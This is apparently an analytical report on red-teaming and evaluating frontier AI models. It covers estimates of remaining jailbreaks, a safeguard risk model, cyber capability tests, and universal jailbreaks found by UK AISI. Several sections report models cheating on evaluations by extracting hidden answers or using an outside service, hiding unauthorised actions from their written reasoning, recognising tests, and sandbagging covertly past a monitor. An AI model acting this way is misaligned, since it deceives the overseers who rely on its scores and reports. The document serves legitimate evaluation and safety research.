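Testers can learn more from a search that finds no flaw if they count the program behaviours they saw only once. Böhme borrowed this idea from ecology, where many species seen only once in a survey suggest that many more remain unseen. The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next sample will reveal something new by dividing the number of things seen exactly once by the number of samples. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code. After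 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new path was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million. The fuzzer found no crash in a week, but the estimates showed how much of the program's reachable behaviour remained unexplored.

This measure is conservative when the search does not adapt, because most new behaviour is harmless. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the older estimator greatly overstated the chance of new behaviour. A tester waiting for the estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would waste seven times as much time with it as with their improved version. A red team could keep a similar record of partial successes, such as a method that worked for only one prohibited request. If the team found a dozen new kinds of partial success in its last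 hundred hours, it probably stopped too early, even if it never found a universal jailbreak.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

A developer cannot infer the number of remaining flaws from a limit on the rate. If two teams search independently, the overlap between their findings can provide a rough count. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

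In a hypothetical test, team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with 4 on both lists. Team B therefore found a third of team A's flaws. If its 10 flaws are also a third of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 18 (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves about 12 that neither has found. The estimated total is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found and m is the number found by both.

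With numbers this small, the estimate is very imprecise. Chapman's standard correction, N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, lowers the estimated total to about 28, with an approximate 95% range that extends to 41. The two lists are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 23 remaining flaws.

The method has been part of software inspection for decades. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces it to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as one catch. They applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs but could not check their estimates, because nobody knew the true number of defects. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for security proposed by Geer, in which one team finds flaws, the company leaves them unfixed, and a second team then searches the same code.

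An AI developer would rather fix a jailbreak on the day it is reported. But if the developer fixes team A's findings before team B starts, team B cannot find them again, and the overlap between their findings shrinks for reasons unrelated to how many flaws remain. The developer can avoid this by having both teams attack the same version at the same time, without contact, and fixing the flaws afterwards.

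A harder problem is that the teams may think alike. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has 40 flaws, of which 10 are easy to find and 30 are hard. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 11 flaws, 6.7 of which the other team also finds, so the formula gives a total of about 18. The teams know of about 15 and conclude that 3 are left, but 25 are. Red-teamers who read the same papers and start with the same published methods will tend to underestimate the remaining flaws in this way. Teams that divide the work, with one on biology and the other on cybersecurity, overestimate them, because they share few findings even if few flaws remain.

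The result does not show which case applies. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a different problem where the true answer was available. The task was to count the AI agents' actions that were missing from every log. In 277 usable runs, the 95% interval from two similar activity logs contained the true number only 10 times. When the calculation also used a different kind of evidence, the final state of the system the agents had worked on, the interval contained the true number 269 times. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time and was hardly wider than before. For safeguard tests, this suggests choosing a second team for its different methods, even if a team much like the first would be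 more skilled.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) provides data on overlap between AI testers' findings. It ran several models twice each as bug-finders on the same software. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the confirmed flaws found in either run were found in both. For two runs of equal size, the overlap formula would imply that they had together found between 77% and 99% of the total. But that total includes at most the flaws that the same model, with the same setup, can find. Another model or a human expert may find flaws that it would miss even in many more runs.

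The two teams also have to use the same definition of a flaw. If both found the same jailbreak but described it so differently that the developer counted it twice, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. Ecologists make the same error when they misread a genetic sample and record a nonexistent animal, which is never caught again. The error is likely with jailbreaks because one underlying weakness can appear in many different wordings.

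### Whether fixing uses up the supply

Developers fix much of what testers report, but security researchers have disputed for more than twenty years whether this makes the number of flaws fall with every round of testing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, still calls it an open question whether finding flaws eventually depletes them.

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a public database of software flaws to test whether finding flaws depletes the supply. If it does, people should find fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it ages. Rescorla found no clear decline in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Even when he analysed the data in a way that exaggerated depletion, the flaws had a half-life of about 2.5 years, and he could not rule out that there was no depletion.

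Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the analysis with better data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, and used its complete source history to determine when each flaw entered the code. Reports of flaws dating from the first version they studied fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of these flaws had already been found. Progress was slow, since half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, though newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

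Ozment and Schechter's study is the more convincing of the two early ones because they dated the flaws more accurately. But they did not know how many people were looking for flaws, or how hard, so fewer reports could also mean less interest. AI developers can avoid this problem by recording their testers' hours. If teams of similar skill need 50 hours to find the first jailbreak, 120 for the next and 400 for the one after that, fewer jailbreaks are left for such teams to find.

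Fixing flaws probably also does less to reduce the number remaining in AI models than it did in OpenBSD. At the end of the study, at least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged from the first version, so repairs accumulated. AI developers replace their models every few months and adjust classifiers in between. Each change can remove old weaknesses by accident and add new ones that no tester has seen.

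How much a fix achieves depends on whether it removes one instance of a flaw or the whole class. Suppose the owner of the cookery assistant learns that a certain wording produces a cheesecake recipe. Blocking that wording removes one instance. If the real cause is that the dessert filter checks only the first page of each reply, many other wordings will still work, and making the filter read every page removes the whole class. Rescorla limited his sceptical argument mainly to new instances of known classes, and thought that research into new classes could well be worthwhile. A fix can also fail to remove even a single instance. According to *SoK*, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes in one study did not fully remove the flaw.

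UK AISI repeatedly found jailbreaks that worked against successive safeguards. The fixes may have blocked only specific jailbreaks and left the underlying weakness in place, or the institute may have found a new class of jailbreak each time. Finding out which requires checking whether later jailbreaks exploited the same weaknesses as earlier ones, because a count of findings and fixes doesn't show this.

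Fixing flaws can help even when the supply is large, provided that attackers would have found the same ones. Thor Lancelot Simon made this objection in a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla in June 2004, saying that in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that how often people independently rediscover flaws was an open question. By one estimate cited in *SoK*, others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) each year. The rate for jailbreaks may be different. If searchers think alike, the overlap estimate will be too low, but the rediscovery rate would be high and the fixes valuable.

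Rescorla also argued that publishing a flaw can do more harm than good, because many users are slow to install the fix and attackers learn of the flaw in the meantime. This argument applies much less to a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can change a classifier for all users at once without publishing the jailbreak. Rescorla noted that fixing flaws privately would change his calculation.

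### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

Whether 330 hours per jailbreak is enough depends on who might attack and how much damage they could do. Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at UK AISI, show how a hypothetical developer could combine these factors in a safety case. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first has experts write a representative set of requests that such a person would need answered. A red team tries to get the answers with the safeguards on, while the developer records how many requests each member completes and how long this takes. If a tester does something that would get an account banned, the test continues but the developer adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates this penalty by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts. The result is E(r), the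 extra time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards. It is a probability distribution, since some attackers will be quicker than others.

The developer then adds this time to the time the same project would take with an unguarded model, and estimates how many attackers would persist for that long. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the harm per success, p(t) the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest. Safeguards lower R by delaying success, so that p(t) stays low for longer. Subtracting the harm that would occur without the model gives the model's contribution.

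An invented example shows how the parts interact. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each success causes $20 million of harm, and nobody could succeed without the model. With an unguarded model, the project takes 20 working days, 60% of attackers persist that long, and a tenth of those who persist succeed. That makes 6 successes and $120 million of harm a year. If attackers must first find a universal jailbreak, which takes 40 working days (close to the 330 hours from the earlier calculation), the project takes 60 days. If only 10% persist that long and a tenth of them still succeed, there is 1 success and $20 million of harm a year. But if someone publishes a working jailbreak, attackers no longer need the extra 40 days, and expected harm returns to a rate of $120 million a year until the developer responds.

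The case therefore depends partly on the speed of that response. Clymer and colleagues suppose that the developer can fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. When they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards with their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only days, and the paper leaves such attacks unresolved. This is a serious limitation for cybersecurity, where an automated attacker might quickly get through hundreds of exchanges with a model.

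The red team's hours are a cautious estimate of the time attackers would need only if the testers are at least as capable and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of getting past safeguards, paying them well for successes and barring them from owning shares in the developer. They would also let testers attempt the requests in any order, an advantage real attackers would lack. These conditions can make the estimate reasonable for novices, but not for the state-backed and criminal groups that OpenAI also lists among possible attackers.

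The paper describes its calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and says that some of its assumptions are false, though developers can choose cautious values to compensate. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. Testers can measure the hours needed to get past safeguards, and a developer can rehearse its response. Experts have to estimate the harm per success, but they can at least study the harm similar events have caused.

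The number of attempts is the least reliable input. Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, failed ones often go unnoticed, and red-teaming cannot show how many people will try. The calculation also treats the number as fixed, although a capable new model or a widely shared jailbreak could encourage people who would otherwise not have tried. Expected harm is proportional to the number of attempts, so if that number is ten times higher, so is the expected harm.

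A developer can instead start with an acceptable limit on expected harm and calculate how many attempts would stay within it. In the invented example, each attempt adds $200,000 of expected harm while the safeguards work and $1.2 million while a jailbreak is circulating. If the limit were $50 million a year, the developer could tolerate 250 attempts a year in the first case but only 41 in the second.

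## Outside tests of what the model can do

Clymer and colleagues begin their risk calculation by estimating how likely an attacker with an unguarded model is to succeed. Capability evaluations provide much of the evidence for that estimate. In tests of Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model, Irregular and UK AISI measured hacking skill, METR measured the length of software tasks the model could complete on its own, and Apollo Research looked for deception and deliberate underperformance.

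### Getting a model to do its best

Refusals can change a score a great deal, which is why testers switch safeguards off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the more capable model released on 3 September, reports a biology test with 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how. Astra answered 63% correctly, compared with an expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused many questions or deliberately left its answers incomplete, and when OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure probably lies in between, since Astra would have got some of those questions wrong. Testers can avoid this guesswork by using a version that never refuses. METR received such a version of Sol as well as the final one, and Irregular tested Sol without the cyber protections that OpenAI uses in deployment.

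Removing refusals is only part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Testers also give the model tools and a harness, the software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep working for hours. They decide how much it may reason before acting, set a budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and repeat each task several times. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a simulated network, and its results were still improving at that limit. In a summary of later work, AISI reports finding that raising such caps also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

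A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, provided the successes are genuine. OpenAI accepts this for both its own tests and outside ones, because longer runs, retraining or a different harness could bring out more ability. As with jailbreaks, a success proves more than a failure, so testers can show that a model needs strong safeguards much more easily than that it doesn't.

### Irregular's attacks on real software

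Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results on three suites. The newest, FrontierCyber, sets the model against current, off-the-shelf software and devices. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look, only a goal that it can verify afterwards. It predicts the difficulty of each challenge in advance, and reports the success rate of whichever harness worked best. OpenAI published the counts:

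| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Medium | 5 of 80 | 10 of 77 |
| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4 of 67 |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |

Sol solved 9.6% of its challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 5.4%. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that Sol is better at hacking. Irregular called Sol "slightly stronger".

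Each success means that the model broke into a product in current use, so the low percentages are not reassuring. In one case, Sol found an unknown flaw in a widely used database server that let someone with a read-only account take control of the database. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Another flaw, in several current phones with the latest security updates, let a malicious app read or change other apps' files. In a third case, Sol had a working exploit five hours after the software's developers added a fix to their code. They released the fix four days later. However, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws, so the public already had access to a model with that skill, behind its own safeguards.

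The second suite, CyScenarioBench, tests whether a model can complete a multi-stage operation. Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved. Its average success rate across all attempts was only 28%, about three points above GPT-5.5's. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, so the 7 of 11 figure matters more in that case. The average is the better guide if the first failure would alert the victim.

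Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 shorter tasks of medium and hard difficulty. Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved every task at least once, and their average success rates were almost the same: 98% for Sol and 100% for GPT-5.5 in simulated network attacks, 91% and 92% in finding and exploiting flaws, and 56% and 54% in evading detection. Irregular judged that Sol still could not reliably run many kinds of operation by itself. Sol did poorly against systems with strong defences, and when it had to make quick decisions or keep a long plan coherent.

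### Simulated networks without defenders

UK AISI tests models with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and cyber ranges, simulated networks where it has to chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

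GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, in 2 of 10 attempts. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, it scored 71.4% against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These results show that two companies had reached about the same level within weeks. They do not rank the two models, because a difference of one completion in ten attempts and a three-point gap on the hardest part of a 95-task suite both mean very little. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI sees such skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer cannot avoid it just by leaving hacking out of the training.

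GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10. If the models were equally able, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, given nine completions in total. Sol is probably better at this task, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure. On expert tasks, Sol scored 95.0% (±9.8 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% (±11.6 points). GPT-5.5's score was almost 14 points higher than in the institute's earlier report, so scores from different rounds of testing are not directly comparable.

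Scores can also differ between checkpoints of the same model. AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The ranges are easier than most real networks. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders and few defensive tools, and is not penalized for setting off an alarm. A third range, Doing Life, adds antivirus software on every machine and disables outdated protocols. Sol never completed it, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. UK AISI concluded that Sol can attack at least small company networks with weak security once someone has given it access and told it to attack.

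That conclusion applies to only some of the attackers OpenAI lists as a concern. Small groups that attack poorly defended targets indiscriminately will find many networks that nobody is monitoring, so the simulation is fairly realistic for them. It offers much less evidence about a state or criminal group trying to break into a bank with a security team on duty.

### How OpenAI arrived at "High" but not "Critical"

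OpenAI's framework sets two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use in practice. It is Critical if it can develop, without human help, working exploits of every severity for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

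The evidence that Sol had reached High was strong and came from several sources. OpenAI's formal indicators were two tests it ran internally. Sol scored 96.7% on the first, a set of 63 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. The second, CVE-Bench, uses known flaws in web applications. Irregular's discoveries in real products and UK AISI's network takeovers supported the same rating, and would have made it hard to dispute even without OpenAI's own tests.

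The judgement that Sol was not Critical depended mainly on VulnLMP, an internal OpenAI evaluation. In VulnLMP, a model searches widely used, hardened software, including browsers, for flaws over several days, pursuing many lines of investigation in parallel. A crash counts only as a lead. To score, the model must produce evidence of real security impact that a separate checking system confirms. Sol found credible flaws and built some components of an exploit, in one case from a flaw that GPT-5.5 could use only to crash the program, but it did not produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was Sol's judgement about which leads to pursue further, and treated the result as evidence for High and against Critical.

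Outside results were consistent with this conclusion but could not have established it on their own. UK AISI's ranges had little of the hardening that the Critical definition requires. Irregular did report weakness against hardened targets, but it ran only nine Elite challenges. Nine failures in nine tries are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to 28% on challenges of that kind. Anyone who doubted OpenAI's choice of targets, harness or scoring in VulnLMP would have had little independent evidence to use instead. There was even less for Terra and Luna, since OpenAI ruled out a Critical rating for them on the grounds that they are smaller and did worse than Sol on tests such as OpenAI's capture-the-flag set.

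The preview period did not change the rating, which OpenAI had already published on the day the preview opened.

Astra's rating shows how much can depend on the developer's own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the Elite challenges. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, partly because of a more demanding test by its own experts. They gave the model a browser and an operating-system kernel to attack, with source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working in parallel), and supervised it without contributing ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit for a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. It produced a working exploit for the kernel in less than 12 hours.

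OpenAI's own test was more alarming here, which counts against the suspicion that internal tests always flatter the model. But the lack of success on Elite challenges in Irregular's testing clearly did not mean that Astra was below Critical, so the same result deserves little weight for Sol. OpenAI has since retired VulnLMP, so its Astra card does not compare the two models on the test that mattered most for Sol's rating.

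### When the model cheats

A score is no longer a lower bound on what the model can do if the model got the answer in a way the test was not meant to allow. METR (2026) reported this problem with Sol on the first day of the preview. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's standard harness, Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

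The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The standard method in effect assumes that Sol could not have solved the tasks honestly, but it may have been able to. Counting the attempts as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. To get a usable number, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

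METR still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it relied partly on the developer's data for the question it was best placed to answer independently. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any based on non-public information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

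In its cyber evaluations, UK AISI saw attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples, against 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. METR, by contrast, had found that Sol cheated more than every other public model. The two organisations used different tasks and instructions, and METR thinks the wording of a task can affect the rate. OpenAI attributes the behaviour METR saw to training that made Sol more persistent, so it sometimes keeps pursuing a task beyond the permitted limits.

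Other developers' models cheat too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from UK AISI, reports that every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service. The institute uses another language model as a monitor to check the full record of each run for cheating, and its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. The monitor misses some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

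Simpler methods of detection worked badly. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's written reasoning also missed many cases. The Decoder reported that Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. The institute believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but that belief depends on how reliably its monitor and reviewers catch cheating. In hacking tests, an attempt to break into the scoring system also demonstrates the skill being tested, so counting it as a plain failure could make the model look safer than it is.

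Memory can inflate a score even when the model follows the rules. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web code. OpenAI suspects that Astra saw some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did far better than Sol on this version, so memory cannot explain all of its improvement over Sol.

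### When the model can tell it is being tested

Cheating can raise a model's score, and sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers it. A model would have to realise it was being tested to sandbag only in tests, so Apollo counts how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. Sol did so in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5.

The lower rate could mean that Sol was less aware of being tested, which would make its results more representative of ordinary use. Or Sol could have been just as aware but said so less often, in which case the results would be no more representative and the problem would be harder to see. Apollo did not claim to know which explanation was right. It also found that Sol was often wrong about a test's purpose, including in about 70% of samples from one sandbagging assessment. Sol's accuracy did not fall when Apollo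 gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. This is more direct evidence than the 16% figure, though it covers only one kind of incentive.

METR reasons similarly about bad behaviour in general. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

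The rates rose again with Astra. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Apollo recorded voiced awareness in 41% of Astra's samples and 28% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 51%. GPT-5.5's rate had been 43% in the earlier comparison, so these percentages evidently vary with the checkpoint, the setting or the tests. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

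OpenAI also tested whether anyone would notice if Astra sandbagged. It told both Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra. Because Astra was following instructions, the result shows that it can sandbag covertly, not that it does so of its own accord.

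Monitors of this kind also have less to read if a model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a human about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and gave a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. A low score from a model like Astra is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than the same score from Sol.

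### Whether the tests still separate strong models

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Several of the tests above have reached that point or are close to it, while others still have plenty of room:

| Test | Results of strong models | Does it still separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, expert tasks | GPT-5.5 85%, Sol 95% | Hardly |
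| UK AISI, The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 2 of 10, Sol 7 of 10 | Yes, but with little room left |
| METR, time horizon | Sol 11 to more than 270 hours | Not reliably |
| Irregular, Atomic Challenges | Sol 22 of 22, Astra 20 of 22 | Slightly, in network attacks and exploitation, where Astra averages 100%; not in evasion |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | Sol 27%, Astra 59% on average | Yes |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber | Sol 34 of 226, Astra 86 of 226 | Yes |

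The models differ most clearly on FrontierCyber. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Astra solved 52 more of the 226 challenges than Sol did, a gap far too large to be chance. Astra's successes also cost about a third as much as Sol's, if both models have the same price per token. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

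Even this suite's results need careful interpretation. Sol solved 4 of 67 Hard challenges in June, about 6%, but 17% in the September comparison. Irregular ran Sol and Astra on the same version of the suite in September but did not explain why Sol's result had changed. Sol also did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The difficulty labels, which Irregular assigns in advance, are therefore at best a rough guide to how hard a challenge will be for a model.

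Tests also still show differences between Anthropic's models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, including UK AISI's ranges, but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, and that Mythos 5 was only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported its strongest overall cyber results up to then for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It also said METR's tests were consistent with its own view that the models' ability to speed up AI research was in line with current trends.

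New tests may soon become too easy. UK AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks eight times as long as the best model can now manage in about 13 months, so a suite with no longer tasks would stop being useful for measuring further progress. In April, AISI already expected that networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and it planned ranges with active monitoring and a real-time response to intrusions. These ranges would be hard enough to measure stronger models, and would also test them against active defenders, which current ranges lack.

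## Repeated attacks on safeguards from preview to launch

Tests with reduced safeguards showed that GPT-5.6 Sol could break into real products and small, poorly defended networks. The public gets Sol with its safeguards on, so the case for releasing it also depended on how hard those safeguards are to bypass. Four private security firms, UK AISI and OpenAI, which used automated tools, all tried to bypass them before the general release on 9 July 2026. OpenAI fixed everything the private firms had reported, but UK AISI broke the safeguards in every round of its testing.

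### Why the testers looked for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI built its cybersecurity safeguards around three possible disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. Each would take so many exchanges with the model that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would rarely finish. With a universal jailbreak, a long attack is only a little harder than a short one, because classifiers that miss the jailbreak once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

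OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It worries less about a single dangerous answer than about a user who repeatedly asks for help with laboratory problems, and it expects frequent refusals or a ban to slow that user down.

OpenAI judged the private firms' jailbreaks in two stages. A jailbreak first had to produce prohibited answers to several sample requests, and OpenAI graded those answers against separate criteria for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI then tried the jailbreak on longer tests such as ExploitBench and CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions each. The longer tests reveal jailbreaks that work for a few answers and then trigger a block, as well as those that confuse the model too much for it to do the work.

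### What OpenAI's automated search found

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. It then tested Sol on CyberGym tasks with the best jailbreak from this search. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability to solve them. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% with the jailbreak. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that figure fell to 0% "for this attack".

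The zero applies only to one jailbreak on one set of cybersecurity tasks, not to variants of that jailbreak, other jailbreaks or requests about biology. OpenAI may have blocked that jailbreak and left the underlying weakness in place. A second search of the same size against the repaired safeguards would have been more informative. If its best attack had also scored close to zero, OpenAI would have had evidence that the repair worked against more than the original jailbreak.

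Before OpenAI knew of this jailbreak, the safeguards stopped about seven-eighths of what it could otherwise have achieved. The 10.0% is therefore a fairer measure than the zero of how they perform against an unfamiliar attack, although it describes only the best attack that one kind of search could find.

### Two system cards, thirteen days apart

OpenAI had finished this work by 26 June, when it opened the preview and published the first GPT-5.6 system card. It said in its announcement that it was releasing the model in phases partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. The preview card included results from outside tests of capabilities and alignment, but on safeguards OpenAI wrote only that experts and external testers had looked for gaps and that testing would continue. By then, the four private firms had been attacking the safeguards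 for 23 days.

OpenAI published the second card with the general release on 9 July. The table of contents in that day's version already lists a section on the private firms and another on UK AISI's attacks, so OpenAI did not add these sections later.

| | Preview card, 26 June | Release card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
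| Private firms' attacks | No section | Four firms; all findings mitigated |
| UK AISI's attacks | No section | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| OpenAI's automated search | Best attack cut from 10% to 0% | The same result |
| Hard cybersecurity cases caught by monitoring | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Hard biology cases caught by monitoring | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The first card described a huge automated search for attacks, a best attack whose success rate had been reduced to zero, and the most intensive safeguard testing OpenAI had ever done. It gave no sign that a government team could get past all the layers, often within hours. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, reasonably guessed from this evidence that the layered approach was "robust for now".

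OpenAI has not published the dates of UK AISI's rounds. If they took place during the preview, continued testing exposed an important problem before the public got access, which is the purpose of a preview. If some took place earlier, OpenAI already knew of universal jailbreaks when it published the first card and left them out. A developer has good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak it has not fixed, but in that case OpenAI could still have reported that testers had found some. This would have helped attackers very little, and outsiders would have known that the zero did not reflect all the test results.

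The omission may not have mattered much for the preview itself, which had about twenty vetted partners, but it mattered more to anyone outside OpenAI trying to judge during those two weeks whether the model was ready for the public.

OpenAI also changed how it described the risk. In the preview card's passage on cybersecurity policy, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them "in real attacks". In the corresponding passage of the July card, it wrote that they were better at this than at reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The new wording is narrower because it leaves out attacks on weakly defended targets and attacks in which a person helps the model. It also fits the outside evidence better, because Sol had taken over UK AISI's undefended network in 7 of 10 attempts. The July card's introduction kept the broader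 wording.

In July, OpenAI also added that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It called this approach conservative and acknowledged that it would get in the way of some legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The figure reflects much broader blocking, but it doesn't measure how many jailbreaks still get through, because it counts only the activity that was blocked.

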